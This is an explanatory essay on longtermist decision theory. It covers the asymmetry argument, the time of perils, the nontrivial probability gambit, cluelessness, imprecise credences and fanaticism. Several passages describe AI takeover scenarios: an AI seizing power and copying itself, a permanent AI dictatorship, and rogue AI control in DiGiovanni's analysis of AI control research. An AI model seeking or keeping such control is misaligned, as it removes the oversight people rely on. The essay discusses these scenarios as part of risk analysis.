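Halving the risk gains 0.5v whether the risk is 20 percent or 2 percent. A higher risk gives us more to remove, but it shortens the future we would be saving in the same proportion, so the level of risk cancels out. People who say that reducing existential risk is astronomically valuable because the risk is very high may therefore be undermining their own argument.

Thorstad tries several changes in assumptions that might make the gain from reducing risk much larger. If later centuries are worth more, the gain is larger, but it stays fairly modest at 20 percent risk per century. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth gains 0.5v if the value of a century grows in proportion to time, 4.5v if it grows with the square of time, and 60.5v if it grows with the cube. Cutting the risk by a tenth in every future century, with no growth in value, gains only about 0.56v.

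These gains are small only by astronomical standards. Suppose v is ten billion lives and the risk stays at 20 percent forever. A 1 in 100,000 improvement in our chance of surviving this century would still be worth about 500,000 lives. If it cost 1 billion dollars, each life would cost 2,000 dollars, half the price of saving a life with mosquito nets. So someone can accept Thorstad's model and still think the money is well spent. But if the billion prevented 0.4 percent of AI catastrophes instead of 1 percent, the nets would be the better choice. On the restricted estimate, the same error would not change the choice.

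### The time of perils

Reducing this century's risk is worth much more if the danger is temporary. Suppose the risk is 20 percent this century and 0.01 percent in every century after that. If we survive this century, civilisation will last 10,000 centuries on average, counting this one. Halving this century's risk raises our chance of surviving it by 10 percentage points, so the gain is 0.1 × 10,000v, or 1,000v. That is 2,000 times the gain from the same cut when the risk stays at 20 percent in every later century.

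The time of perils is the hypothesis that existential risk is high now but will later fall to a very low level and stay there. If present risk is high, even Greaves and MacAskill's restricted estimate of 10^14 future lives depends on something like this hypothesis, because it assumes that humanity survives for 10,000 centuries, with ten billion lives in each.

The danger also has to end soon. If it lasts for N centuries, counting this one, and the risk then falls to q, Thorstad's formula for the gain is:

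gain = fv[1 − (1 − r)^N] + f × r × (1 − r)^(N − 1) × v(1 − q) ÷ q

The first part is the value gained during the dangerous centuries, which can never exceed v. The second is the value gained afterwards, and it shrinks quickly as N grows, because we have to survive all the other dangerous centuries to receive it. For halving a 20 percent risk this century, the formula gives:

| Dangerous centuries | Later risk 1% | Later risk 0.1% | Later risk 0.01% |
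|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10v | 100v | 1,000v |
| 2 | 8.1v | 80v | 800v |
| 5 | 4.4v | 41v | 410v |
| 10 | 1.8v | 14v | 135v |
| 20 | 0.6v | 1.9v | 15v |
| 50 | 0.5v | 0.5v | 0.5v |

Thorstad compares a person who has a 20 percent chance of dying on each day of this weekend only with one who faces that risk every day for a year. The first should do a great deal to survive the weekend, but the second will almost certainly die within the year even after surviving the weekend, and would do better to enjoy the time left.

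The astronomer Carl Sagan, who popularised the idea of a time of perils, thought that humanity had gained power faster than wisdom and would be safer once its wisdom caught up. Ord makes a similar argument about virtues such as patience and unity. Thorstad objects that neither explains why these qualities should improve enough. For example, if a country with 5 percent of the world's population began to care equally about everyone, it would have at most 20 times as much reason to reduce a global risk, whereas lowering that risk from 20 percent to 0.01 percent would require a 2,000-fold reduction.

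Leopold Aschenbrenner argued on economic grounds in 2020 that people should spend a growing share of their income on safety as they get richer, because additional consumption does less for them and they have more to lose. In his model, risk can rise for centuries before it falls towards zero. Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments for the time of perils, but points out that the model treats consumption as the source of risk, whereas the threats that worry people most come from new technology. Safety technology can be dangerous too, since a system that deflects asteroids away from Earth could also direct one towards it. Aschenbrenner's result also assumes that societies spend the best possible amount on safety, although every country has an incentive to let others pay.

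Settling other planets would protect us from asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Ord puts the total natural risk this century at only 1 in 10,000, compared with 1 in 6 for all existential risks. A colony on Mars would probably not survive a hostile AI that had taken over Earth. If new technology made this century dangerous, more powerful technology could make later centuries worse.

Thorstad leaves one argument aside as too large for the paper, that advanced AI might itself end the time of perils, perhaps by putting civilisation under the control of a single entity able to manage every other risk. This would explain why the danger is concentrated around the arrival of transformative AI. It is probably the best reason to take the hypothesis seriously, since an AI that could watch for engineered pathogens everywhere might reduce risk far more than gradual gains in wisdom would. But the AI would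 have to remain in control for thousands of centuries, and its rule would have to be good. A permanent AI dictatorship might make extinction very unlikely and still be an existential catastrophe. (How much credence the time of perils needs before it should affect our decisions is a separate question.)

### Risk that falls slowly

Sceptics can object that a very long future requires absurd confidence, because the risk in the hundredth century, for example, would have to be almost zero. Defenders of the argument can reply that the expected length of the future is infinite even if risk falls much more slowly. Suppose we survive this century, and the risk in century N is 1/N. It is then 50 percent in the second century, 2 percent in the fiftieth and 1 percent in the hundredth, none of which seems overconfident. The chance of surviving through century N is:

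1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … × (N − 1)/N = 1/N

To find the expected number of centuries, we add up the chances of surviving each one:

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5 + …

This sum has no upper limit. The terms 1/3 and 1/4 add up to more than 1/2, and so do the next four terms, the next eight, the next sixteen and so on, so we can keep adding halves forever.

The mathematics is correct, but the sum grows extremely slowly. If people never leave Earth and it becomes uninhabitable in a billion years, the sum stops after 10 million centuries, and the total is only about 17. Suppose instead that the risk starts at 20 percent, as in the earlier examples, and falls to 1/6 next century, 1/7 in the century after that, and so on. If we survive this century, the expected length is then about 73 centuries. Halving this century's risk gains 7.3v, which is much more than 0.5v but far less than 1,000v.

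The reply is far stronger if later centuries are worth more. If century N is worth N times as much as this one, its greater value almost exactly offsets our smaller chance of reaching it, so each of the 10 million centuries adds roughly the same expected value. Halving this century's risk then gains about 5 million v. So this defence of the argument requires later centuries to be worth more, as well as risk to fall, unless the future can be endless.

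The reason the risk appears to fall also matters. Tarsney (2020), in a draft of *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, observes that if the risk is constant but unknown, our estimate of it should fall the longer we survive, because survival is evidence that the risk was low all along. If we initially treat every possible level of risk per century as equally likely, as Laplace's rule does, the chance of surviving N centuries is 1/(N + 1), and the expected length of the future is again infinite.

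But a fall in our estimate of the risk does not help the asymmetry argument if the risk itself is constant. In Thorstad's model, cutting a constant risk by a fraction f gains fv whatever the risk is, so it gains fv even when we don't know the risk. Uncertainty adds nothing because the longest futures are the ones with hardly any risk to remove. Greaves and MacAskill also estimate a fractional cut for AI, assuming that a billion dollars would prevent 1 percent of the catastrophes that would otherwise happen. The 1/N reply therefore needs the risk itself to fall.

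### Effects that do not last

However long the future is, our actions can improve it only for as long as their effects last. A later government may repeal an AI safety law, or we may develop a safety technique that another country would have developed a year later anyway. Greaves and MacAskill accept that the effects of some decisions fade so fast that the near future matters most, but they deny that this is true of how a society spends its money. Their reason is that some states of the world persist once they begin. Extinction is one, because humanity is very unlikely to evolve again. Rule by an AI that seized power, or inherited it from a dictator, might be another, since the AI could copy itself and would not die of old age. If we can influence which of these states the world enters, the effect may last as long as civilisation does.

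Christian Tarsney's epistemic challenge is the objection that we cannot predict the effects of our actions well enough to improve the far future. *The epistemic challenge to longtermism* (2023) compares two ways to spend $1 million. One is to fund public health programmes in poor countries, which would provide about 10,000 years of healthy life. The other is to slightly raise the probability that civilisation still exists in a thousand years. In each year after that, there is the same small probability that some event will undo the difference. A later catastrophe might destroy the civilisation we had saved, or, if we had died out, another intelligent species might have taken our place.

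If such events happen at a rate of k per year, the chance that the difference has lasted t years is e^(−kt). Tarsney multiplies this by the value of civilisation in year t, adds up the results over all future years, and multiplies the total by the initial increase in the chance of survival.

Tarsney deliberately chose assumptions unfavorable to the long-term project. One is that if all of humanity spent a thousand years working on nothing but its own survival, it could raise its chance of surviving that long by only 1 percentage point. A million dollars buys a proportional share of that effort, which raises the chance by about 2 in 100 trillion.

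In the "steady state" model, civilisation stays in the solar system and remains about as valuable each year as it is today. The long-term project then beats public health only if events that undo its effect happen less often than about once in 80 million years. In the "cubic growth" model, civilisation expands into space at a tenth of the speed of light, so the number of stars within reach grows roughly with the cube of time. The long-term project then beats public health if such events happen less often than about once in 7,400 years, or about 1.3 percent per century. This condition is much easier to meet than the 0.01 percent in the time-of-perils example, though it depends on civilisation settling other star systems.

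The cubic growth model is extremely sensitive to how long effects last. If events that would undo the effects occur every 1,000 years on average, the long-term project is worth about 0.0003 times as much as the public health programmes. If they occur every 10,000 years, it is worth 3.3 times as much, and if they occur every 100,000 years, about 33,000 times as much. Each tenfold increase in the average interval multiplies the project's value by about 10,000, because the effect lasts ten times as long and civilisation has time to reach about a thousand times as many stars.

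We can also put Greaves and MacAskill's AI estimate into Tarsney's steady state model. One chance in 100,000 for a billion dollars is one in 100 million for a million dollars, which is 500,000 times Tarsney's figure. If that increase in the chance of survival lasted for the first thousand years, the project would be the better choice even if events undid its effect as often as once every 170 years. So if Greaves and MacAskill's estimate is right, the argument could hold even if humanity never settles space, but with Tarsney's figure it probably could not. Neither estimate of how much a given sum can reduce the risk is based on direct evidence.

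Tarsney concludes that the case for longtermism looks robust for people who simply maximise expected value. On some plausible views of the world, though, the case depends heavily on tiny probabilities of astronomical payoffs, and not everyone accepts that such probabilities should count in full.

The agency cannot simply add 10^14 future lives to its calculation, because its backup systems will wear out and its trained staff will retire within a few decades. Its preparations can affect the far future only if they help prevent a catastrophe from which humanity would never recover, and a 1 percent reduction in one country's economic losses is very weak evidence that they would.

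## Whether one credible high-stakes scenario is enough

In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad concluded that the time of perils hypothesis is probably false. Suppose we agree, and give it a credence of only 1 percent. Halving this century's existential risk would gain 1,000v if the hypothesis were true, but only 0.5v if the risk stayed at 20 percent in every century. The expected gain is:

(0.01 × 1,000v) + (0.99 × 0.5v) = 10v + 0.495v ≈ 10.5v

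About 95 percent of this gain comes from the time of perils hypothesis, which we think is almost certainly false. The likelier model would contribute more only if our credence in the time of perils were below about 1 in 2,000.

In 2025, the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell turned this arithmetic into a general rule that one credible model with extremely high stakes is enough to make the expected stakes high, even if we are 99 percent confident in a model with low stakes. Thorstad (2025), in *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)*, quotes Chappell's conclusion that anyone who wants to rule out high stakes must show that the most favourable scenario is "not just unlikely, but vanishingly so". Homeowners reason similarly when they buy fire insurance, although they are almost sure that their house won't burn down.

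### The chance that a calculation is wrong

Chappell was extending an argument by Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*. Some people had feared that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, might destroy humanity, and scientists had published reports on the danger. Ord and colleagues point out that a report of this kind gives the chance of a catastrophe only on the assumption that its own argument is sound. The full chance is:

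(chance of catastrophe if the argument is sound × chance that it is sound) + (chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed × chance that it is flawed)

Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, but we think there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that its argument is flawed. Suppose also that if it is flawed, the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 1,000. The overall chance is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw.

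A 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if they all received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Hospital staff get about 1 to 2 percent of drug doses wrong, even though such mistakes can kill patients.

Ord and colleagues argue that extra doubt is more likely to raise an estimate of one in a billion than to lower it, because almost any other figure is higher. The same doubt would hardly change an estimate of 10 percent, and it would lower an estimate close to 100 percent.

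Thorstad's figure of 0.5v is also very low, and it depends on the assumption that risk never falls, so doubts about that assumption mostly raise it. But the time of perils hypothesis also relies on a very low estimate, a 0.01 percent risk in every later century. Suppose each new century brings a separate 1 percent chance that the reasons for expecting such safety no longer hold, perhaps because of a new technology, and that the risk in such a century is 10 percent. The average risk is then about 0.11 percent, and halving this century's risk gains about 91v instead of 1,000v. A single 1 percent chance that the reasons were wrong from the start would reduce the gain much less, to about 990v.

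### Rival scenarios

Thorstad calls Chappell's move the "nontrivial probability gambit". When critics object that a claim is implausible and lacks evidence, longtermists who use the gambit assign the claim a probability too large to ignore instead of answering the objection. Because the future could be so large, even a small probability then yields a very large expected value. Another of Thorstad's examples comes from a blogger known as Bentham's Bulldog, who gives Bostrom's estimate of 10^52 future lives a 0.01 percent chance of being right. That leaves 10^48 expected lives, so cutting existential risk by 1 in 10^20 saves 10^28 of them. The blogger then suggests a one-in-a-trillion chance of a far larger population, which would make these numbers small by comparison.

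One trouble with arguing this way is that anyone can invent a rival scenario. Pascal's wager holds that we should believe in God because even a small chance of an infinite reward outweighs everything else. According to the many gods objection, there might instead be a god who punishes believers forever, and the wager gives us no reason to ignore that one. Thorstad invents a "time of carols", in which someone ties up everybody in the future and makes them listen to Christmas carols without end. If a scenario gets 1 percent merely because its stakes are enormous, the time of carols should get 1 percent too. Should it be as bad as a safe future would be good, the two would cancel out:

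(0.01 × 1,000v) + (0.01 × −1,000v) = 0

Thorstad argues that we have to compare how plausible the scenarios are, and that the size of the stakes doesn't help us do it. He does not want people to add up invented scenarios, and would give the time of carols a probability below 10^-100.

A permanent AI dictatorship is a more serious rival scenario than the carols, because it could also keep extinction risk very low. If a fifth of long, safe futures were as bad as the rest were good, the time-of-perils scenario would add 6v instead of 10v, and if half were that bad, it would add nothing.

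### How probable a detailed story can be

Thorstad also argues that a detailed claim about the far future should have a very low probability until someone gives good reasons to raise it. Countless incompatible claims are possible, and their probabilities cannot add up to more than 100 percent. If there were a million, their average probability could not exceed one in a million.

The versions of the time of perils that support the largest estimates combine at least four claims:

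- Existential risk is very high now, perhaps 10 to 20 percent this century.
- It will fall sharply within a few centuries.
- It will fall by a factor of perhaps 10,000 to 100,000.
- It will then stay that low, without exception, for a million years or more.

If each claim has a 10 percent chance of being true and they are independent, the chance that all four are true is 1 in 10,000. The hypothesis then adds 0.1v to the expected gain, a fifth of the 0.5v from the model with constant risk. Thorstad does not commit to a figure, but says that even 10^-15 is not obviously too low.

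However, the claims are probably not independent. If risk will fall soon because an AI can manage every other danger, that AI may also be the reason risk will fall so far and stay low. Suppose the first claim has a 10 percent chance of being true and, if it is true, each of the others in turn has a 50 percent chance. The combined probability is 1.25 percent, which adds 12.5v. So one mechanism that would make several claims true can raise the probability of the hypothesis more than a separate argument for each claim.

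The four claims don't all have to be true, either. If risk falls only to 1 percent after this century, halving this century's risk gains 10v. A 10 percent credence in that more modest story adds 1v, ten times as much as the full story adds at 1 in 10,000. The modest story is easier for defenders of the argument to support, though the gain is not astronomical.

### The cost of using the argument repeatedly

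Longtermists can answer many objections in the same way, by assigning a small probability to the disputed claim. They might give 1 percent to the time of perils, 1 percent to an enormous future population, and a small credence to a moral theory that supports pursuing tiny chances of vast value. Thorstad observes that each use reduces the expected value of their projects, so they cannot keep doing this indefinitely.

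Greaves and MacAskill's estimates for AI show how quickly repeated discounting lowers the estimated benefit. On their restricted estimate of 10^14 future lives, money spent on reducing AI risk saves 4,000 times as many lives as the same amount spent on mosquito nets. Multiplying by 1 percent once reduces this to 40 times as many. Doing so twice reduces it to 0.4 times as many, which makes the nets the better choice. On their main estimate of 10^24 future lives, spending on AI risk still saves more lives than the nets after six such reductions, but not after seven.

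This calculation is fair only if the estimate doesn't already include the doubt in question. Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate averages over many possible futures, so reducing it for doubt about population size would count that doubt twice.

Thorstad adds that some arguments for longtermism need AI spending to be much better than the alternatives. Greaves and MacAskill argue, for example, that when the stakes are very high, we ought to choose nearly the best option even if we would rather do something else. A fortyfold advantage supports that argument much less than a trillionfold advantage would.

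### What Chappell and Thorstad still disagree about

Chappell replied in the comments on Thorstad's essay that the 1 percent was only an illustration. He said he had meant to correct a mistake in reasoning, because Thorstad had called the arguments for the time of perils "inconclusive" and the hypothesis probably false in his paper, as if that were enough to dismiss it. Thorstad answered that philosophers already understand how uncertainty affects expected value, and that he leaves readers to decide how improbable the hypothesis is.

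Thorstad and Chappell also disagree about who has to provide the evidence. Thorstad wants longtermists to argue at length for any substantial probability they give the scenario. Chappell objects that this treats Thorstad's own priors as the default, even though near-certainty that risk will never fall is also a strong claim. Chappell thinks declining to give a probability doesn't help, because in practice it amounts to giving the scenario no weight.

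Chappell is right that "probably false" is not enough. But we need evidence about the future to choose between a probability of 1 percent, which adds 10v, and 1 in 10,000, which adds 0.1v. The time of perils has some support that the time of carols lacks, because most people want to avoid disasters and will try to prevent them, whereas hardly anyone wants a future of compulsory carols. That seems to justify a probability above 1 in 10,000 for the modest version in which risk falls to 1 percent, but it is much weaker evidence that people will prevent every disaster for a million years.

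Even a high credence in the time of perils hypothesis would not show that a particular project is valuable, because a long and valuable future can be likely but still very hard to make more likely.

### Letting one number decide

Some critics object to any method that lets a single uncertain number settle a decision. *A Case Against Strong Longtermism*, an essay for effective altruists, draws on Karnofsky's distinction between "sequence thinking" and "cluster thinking". In sequence thinking, people make a best guess at each step and multiply the guesses. In cluster thinking, they ask what several perspectives recommend and limit the influence of each, especially those that rest on poor estimates.

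The essay compares a grant to legal scholars drafting a model treaty on space settlement with a grant for malaria prevention in Nigeria. A cluster thinker would notice that the scholars have little influence on governments and no record of getting treaties adopted. A sequence thinker might fund them anyway, because a large enough future population compensates for any small chance of success.

*A Case Against Strong Longtermism* supports cluster thinking with an example from investment. An amateur investor who is convinced that Indian shares will do best should usually still hold a diversified fund, because people who try to beat the market mostly fail. The essay acknowledges that an expected value calculation can lead to the same choice if the investor starts with a strong prior against beating the market, which would lower the estimate for Indian shares.

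Limiting the influence of unlikely scenarios can also rule out sensible precautions. If a scenario with a 1 percent probability never gets more than 1 percent of the weight in a decision, a homeowner will never buy fire insurance. We need a way to weigh well-supported dangers in proportion to their size while limiting the influence of badly supported ones, and cluster thinking leaves this to judgement.

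### Unforeseeable effects

Chappell's rule has an exception. A chance of making the future much better does not guarantee high net stakes, because the same action might be just as likely to make it much worse. For example, a bell curve centred on zero includes small probabilities of very large gains, but its average is zero. Chappell thinks that many actions have no comparable downside. Philosophers who write about cluelessness, the inability to say whether an action's long-run effects are good or bad on balance, doubt this.

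*Cluelessness* (Greaves 2016) begins with a person who stops to help an elderly woman across the road. Stopping delays them both and slightly delays many people they meet. Some of those people will conceive a child that day, and a delay of a few seconds is very likely to change which child they have. Everything that child does, and all its consequences, are then partly effects of helping the woman, and these effects are almost certain to matter more than the help itself.

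The unpredictable effects of helping someone won't cancel out exactly in reality. If we add up 10,000 independent effects, each equally likely to be +1 or −1, the total is typically around 100 in one direction or the other. But Greaves argues that such effects cancel in expectation, because we have no reason to think that helping leads to the better set of children rather than the worse one. We should give both possibilities the same probability, so the decision depends only on the direct effects of helping.

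This reasoning depends on a principle of indifference, under which we give equal probabilities to possibilities when our evidence doesn't favour any of them. The principle can contradict itself. If we know only that someone is about to take a book from a shelf, the probability that the book is red seems to be one half if the options are red and not red, but one tenth if we list ten possible colours. Greaves thinks the principle is still safe in simple cases like helping the woman. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that the distinction between simple and complex cases fails, and that cluelessness is a worse problem than Greaves believes.

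In the complex cases, we have reasons to expect particular long-run effects, but those reasons conflict. Mogensen (2019) discusses Greaves's example of mosquito nets in *Maximal cluelessness*. Saving children's lives may make the future population larger or smaller, and there is some evidence for each. We also have reasons to think a larger population would be good and reasons to think it would be bad. Private funding of the nets may affect local politics too. These considerations aren't obviously balanced, so the principle of indifference doesn't apply.

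Mogensen compares the Against Malaria Foundation, which can save a young child's life for about $4,500, with the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which spends about $7,500 to grant a sick child's wish. Most effective altruists consider the choice easy. Mogensen argues that someone who cares only about doing the most good, counting all effects, need not prefer either charity.

### Credences that are ranges

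That conclusion depends on imprecise credences, which are ranges instead of single numbers. In an example from Elga's *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp* (2010), a stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste out of a bag, and the question is how likely the next object is to be toothpaste. According to a later discussion of the paper under the same title, many philosophers find any single answer arbitrary and would give a range, such as 10 to 80 percent.

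Mogensen represents such a state of mind as a set of probability functions, each of which assigns precise probabilities. An action's expected value then depends on the function. The rule Mogensen considers, maximality, is to prefer one action to another only if its expected value is higher under every function in the set.

Suppose that a project's expected value, compared with doing nothing, ranges from −5 to +10 depending on which function we use. The project is better than doing nothing on some functions but not on others, so the rule doesn't settle the choice. If we improve the project in a way that certainly adds 1, the range becomes −4 to +11, and the choice is still unsettled. A gain of 1 would have been enough if the project and doing nothing had been exactly equal, but with this range it takes a gain of more than 5.

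Elga argues that perfectly rational people never have imprecise credences, because someone with imprecise credences could turn down a series of bets that is certain to pay. Suppose someone offers you two bets on whether the stranger's next object is toothpaste. With the first, you lose $10 if it is and win $15 if it isn't. With the second, you win $15 if it is and lose $10 if it isn't. Taking both guarantees you $5. But if your credence that it is toothpaste ranges from 10 to 80 percent, the expected value of the first bet runs from −$5 to +$12.50, and that of the second from −$7.50 to +$10. Because either expected value could be negative, maximality allows you to refuse each bet when it comes.

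One answer is to treat the two bets as a single plan and accept both. Anthony DiGiovanni, a researcher who defends cluelessness, gives a similar answer to related arguments in a 2026 summary, *Cluelessness: Summary of the argument, why it matters, and counterarguments*. He finds the case for imprecision more plausible than those arguments' assumption that people must make each choice without regard to their earlier choices. This defence is reasonable when you know that both bets are coming, but less reassuring for a funder who receives proposals one at a time.

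### AI safety work that might speed up AI

DiGiovanni gives another reason for imprecision, which he calls unawareness. We haven't thought of some consequences, and we can describe others only vaguely. "Misaligned AI takes over" covers both futures in which AI leaves people a share of the universe and futures in which it turns everything into paperclips. We can't give such a mixture a precise value, and nobody has a good basis for weighing its parts.

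DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, applies this to AI control, research on keeping AI systems from causing harm even if they have the wrong goals. The research is meant to make an AI takeover less likely. But it might also speed up the development of more capable AI, make companies complacent, draw people away from more useful work, or intensify a race between countries that ends in war.

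DiGiovanni sorts the long-run future into four outcomes: control by rogue AI, control by benevolent humans, control by malevolent humans, and everything else. The value of the research is the sum of the changes it makes to each outcome's probability, each multiplied by that outcome's value. Each row of the table changes one assumption, and the probability of "everything else" adjusts where necessary. The other inputs also differ from row to row.

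| Assumption that changes | More favourable | Result | Less favourable | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of a future under benevolent humans | 2.0 | +0.0058 | 0.2 | −0.0122 |
| Change in the chance of rogue AI control | −0.5 points | +0.0005 | +0.5 points | −0.0045 |
| Rise in the chance of benevolent human control | 0.2 points | +0.0010 | 0.04 points | −0.0003 |

In the top row, the research lowers the chance of rogue AI control by 2 percentage points and raises the chance of benevolent human control by 1. The research still does harm overall if a future under benevolent humans is worth only 0.2, because the rogue AI's future is worth 0.7 in this row.

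DiGiovanni admits that the numbers are made up, but argues that nobody has grounds for narrower ranges. That conclusion is too hasty, because the harm in the top row depends on assuming that rogue AI would produce a future more than three times as good as benevolent humans would, and many people will feel entitled to reject that. The middle row is harder to dismiss, since it requires only that the research speeds up AI, or encourages carelessness, enough to outweigh its intended effect.

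Greaves and MacAskill accept that credences about AI may be imprecise but deny that the ranges are this wide. In a passage DiGiovanni quotes, they say that no reasonable set of credences includes one on which work on AI risk saves only 0.001 lives per $100. DiGiovanni thinks they underestimate how easily such work could backfire.

Suppose a safety project lowers the chance of an AI catastrophe by 3 in a million because companies adopt its methods. It also helps them build powerful AI sooner, which raises the chance by between 1 and 5 in a million. The net effect could be anything from lowering the risk by 2 in a million to raising it by 2 in a million. If better methods lowered the chance by another 1 in a million, the project could still be harmful overall, but evidence that the speed-up adds at most 2 in a million would show that the project reduces risk. A funder may therefore gain more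 by studying how companies use safety research than by paying for a slightly better technique.

DiGiovanni rejects the common reply that the consequences we haven't thought of should cancel out because we don't know which way they point, arguing that the symmetry breaks as soon as we discover one of them. For example, when we learn that safety research can make companies complacent, we should probably become more suspicious that it has other harmful effects, but we can't say how much more. This is a good reason not to assume that unknown effects balance exactly, but it doesn't show that they are large enough to reverse the judgement about every project.

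### Whether cluelessness drops out

Chappell applies the rule-in argument to cluelessness as well. Suppose we are unsure whether we are clueless about the far future. If we are, we have no reason to prefer one action to another. If we aren't, we can reasonably expect a global nuclear war to be bad for the long run and good government to be good for it. So as long as we give some credence to the view that we aren't clueless, we should act on that view. Chappell compares this to moral nihilism, the view that nothing matters. A nihilist has no reason to oppose anything, so a small credence that something matters is enough to guide us.

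This works if being clueless means that each action has an expected value of exactly zero. If it means a range of expected values, the combined result is also a range. Suppose a project is worth +3 on the informative view and somewhere between −5 and +10 on the clueless view. If we give each view a credence of 50 percent, the result runs from −1 to +6.5, and we can't tell whether the project is worth funding. If we give the clueless view only 30 percent, the result runs from +0.6 to +5.1, and the project is worth funding. With these numbers, the whole range is positive only if our credence in cluelessness is below 37.5 percent. A wider range would require more confidence that we aren't clueless.

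Another reply is that some actions are obviously better than others, so any argument to the contrary must contain a mistake. DiGiovanni lists Chappell and Mogensen among the people who have given this reply. He answers that we can't directly see which action has the better total consequences, because that depends on effects far beyond anything we have experienced. We can trust our intuition that a sandwich is a better lunch than gravel because we understand food and have eaten many lunches, but we have no such experience of shaping a civilisation for a million years.

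### Ways to choose without a precise number

In August 2026, the Effective Altruism Forum held a competition for critiques of DiGiovanni's argument. Aldred and Tremlett (2026), in *Results: Cluelessness Critiques Competition*, report that it received 76 essays. Mogensen, DiGiovanni and the researcher Jesse Clifton judged the competition. They awarded the smaller prizes but withheld a prize of up to $50,000 because no essay had significantly changed their minds. DiGiovanni was judging criticism of his own argument, so the withheld prize is not strong evidence that the argument is sound.

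The winner was Elliott Thornley, who had earlier written with Shulman about how much governments should pay to prevent catastrophes. Thornley showed that imprecise credences can still rule out some options. Suppose a funder has two probability functions and three possible projects:

| Project | Expected value under function 1 | Expected value under function 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 10 |
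| C | 4 | 4 |

Neither A nor B beats C under both functions, so maximality allows the funder to choose C. But tossing a coin between A and B has an expected value of 5 under both functions, which is better than C. The funder can therefore reject C, which isn't the best project under either function. Mogensen had already acknowledged that maximality can permit such options and that this is a fault.

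According to Aldred and Tremlett, Clifton liked this argument but doubted that it offers much guidance. Being best under one set of probabilities is weak support for an option. For example, working for a relatively responsible AI company might be the best choice under one set and terrible under another that favours campaigning for a pause.

Magnus Vinding, who shared second place, proposed replacing the yes-or-no verdict with degrees. One of Vinding's formulas divides the difference between the midpoints of two ranges by the sum of their half-widths. For the project worth between −5 and +10, compared with doing nothing at 0, the result is 2.5 ÷ 7.5, or 0.33. After a gain of 1 it is 3.5 ÷ 7.5, or 0.47, so the improvement now makes a difference. Clifton objected that the ends of such ranges are hopelessly vague. If the bottom of the original range were −10 instead of −5, the midpoint and the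 result would both be 0, and the project would rate no better than doing nothing.

The other second-placed essay defended a form of bracketing, which means basing a decision only on the consequences we are not clueless about. People who do this can still prefer mosquito nets to granting wishes, because they know the nets save children now. DiGiovanni thinks bracketing would arguably favour work with near-term benefits, though he doubts the best-justified versions would give clear advice. Nets will probably benefit some people in the far future and harm others, and it is not obvious that we may leave those people out.

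The agency with a billion dollars can avoid most of these problems as long as it counts only its own country's losses over the next five years. Backup systems and trained staff are unlikely to speed up AI, and officials can check whether they work. A foundation that paid for the same preparations to protect the far future would have to explain why their long-run effects are good on balance. If it can't, it may still fund them out of concern for people alive now, but it would then rely on the version of the asymmetry argument that compares ordinary costs and benefits.

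## Whether very small probabilities should count in full

A foundation that hopes to protect the far future may have only a minute chance of changing it. If the foundation maximises expected value, a large enough future makes up for any probability above zero. It must then accept fanaticism, the principle that any certain good is worse than some tiny chance of a sufficiently greater good. In an example from *Tiny probabilities of great value*, fanaticism implies that a tiny chance of a sufficiently better utopia is preferable to a guaranteed one, however good the guaranteed one would be.

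Pascal's mugging shows how maximising expected value can let a very small probability of a huge payoff determine what you should do. Yudkowsky described the case in 2007, and Bostrom later turned it into a dialogue in which the mugger has no weapon and offers a reward instead. The Worldview Investigations Team at the research organisation Rethink Priorities gives a simple version. Your wallet holds 1 dollar, and the mugger promises to bring you 1 billion dollars tomorrow if you hand it over. If you think there is more than a 1 in a billion chance that the mugger will pay, handing it over maximises expected value. If your credence is only 1 in a trillion, the mugger can promise 2 trillion dollars. You can keep your dollar and still maximise expected value only if your credence falls at least as fast as the promises grow.

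In *In defence of fanaticism*, Wilkinson describes a choice between spending $2,000 on mosquito nets, which would save one life for certain, and spending it on research into running happy minds on an exotic form of matter, which might allow infinitely many of them to exist. Even if the research has a 1 in 10^100 chance of success, it has the higher expected value. But it will almost certainly achieve nothing, and the person the nets would have saved will die of malaria. Wilkinson shares the intuition that funding the research is the wrong choice, but argues that rejecting fanaticism has worse consequences.

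### A chain of small trades

Suppose you can save one life for certain, and someone offers you a 99.9999 percent chance of saving 10 billion lives instead. That seems an excellent trade. The next offer multiplies your chance by 0.999999 again and the number of lives by a far larger factor, and it also seems worth accepting. After about 14 million such trades, your chance is below one in a million, and further trades can make it as small as you like. If every option is better than the one before it, the last is better than the first, so a tiny chance of saving a vast number of people is better than saving one for certain.

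The argument assumes transitivity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. It also assumes what Wilkinson calls Minimal Tradeoffs, that a large enough increase in the prize can always make up for some slight proportional loss of probability. A critic who keeps transitivity has to reject Minimal Tradeoffs and accept that, at some point in the chain, no prize, however large, justifies giving up another millionth of the chance of success. Wilkinson credits the argument to the philosopher Nicholas Beckstead and considers it the least compelling in the paper, because a critic may be willing to accept this consequence.

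Wilkinson doesn't trust our intuitions about small probabilities. In one experiment, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1 in 100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a 1 in a million chance. Barrett (*In Defence of Moderation*) replies that our conviction that fanaticism is wrong grows stronger as we reflect on it. The experiment is a good reason not to treat 1 percent as zero, but it gives little evidence about how to treat a probability of 1 in 10^100.

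### The Indus Valley and a distant galaxy

Wilkinson puts more weight on an argument about the ancient Indus Valley, a civilisation that archaeologists still know fairly little about. If you reject fanaticism, you think that some long shot is no better than a small certain gain. But the total value of the world also includes the value of everything that happened in the Indus Valley, which you cannot affect. If you are so uncertain about that value that it could quite possibly be extremely high or extremely low, the small certain gain hardly changes your chance of reaching any given total, and the long shot can raise that chance by more. With the right kind of uncertainty, the long shot gives you at least as good a chance of reaching every possible total, and a better chance of reaching some, so you should choose it. Yet you also know that if you found out exactly what happened there, you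 would go back to thinking the long shot no better, whatever you found.

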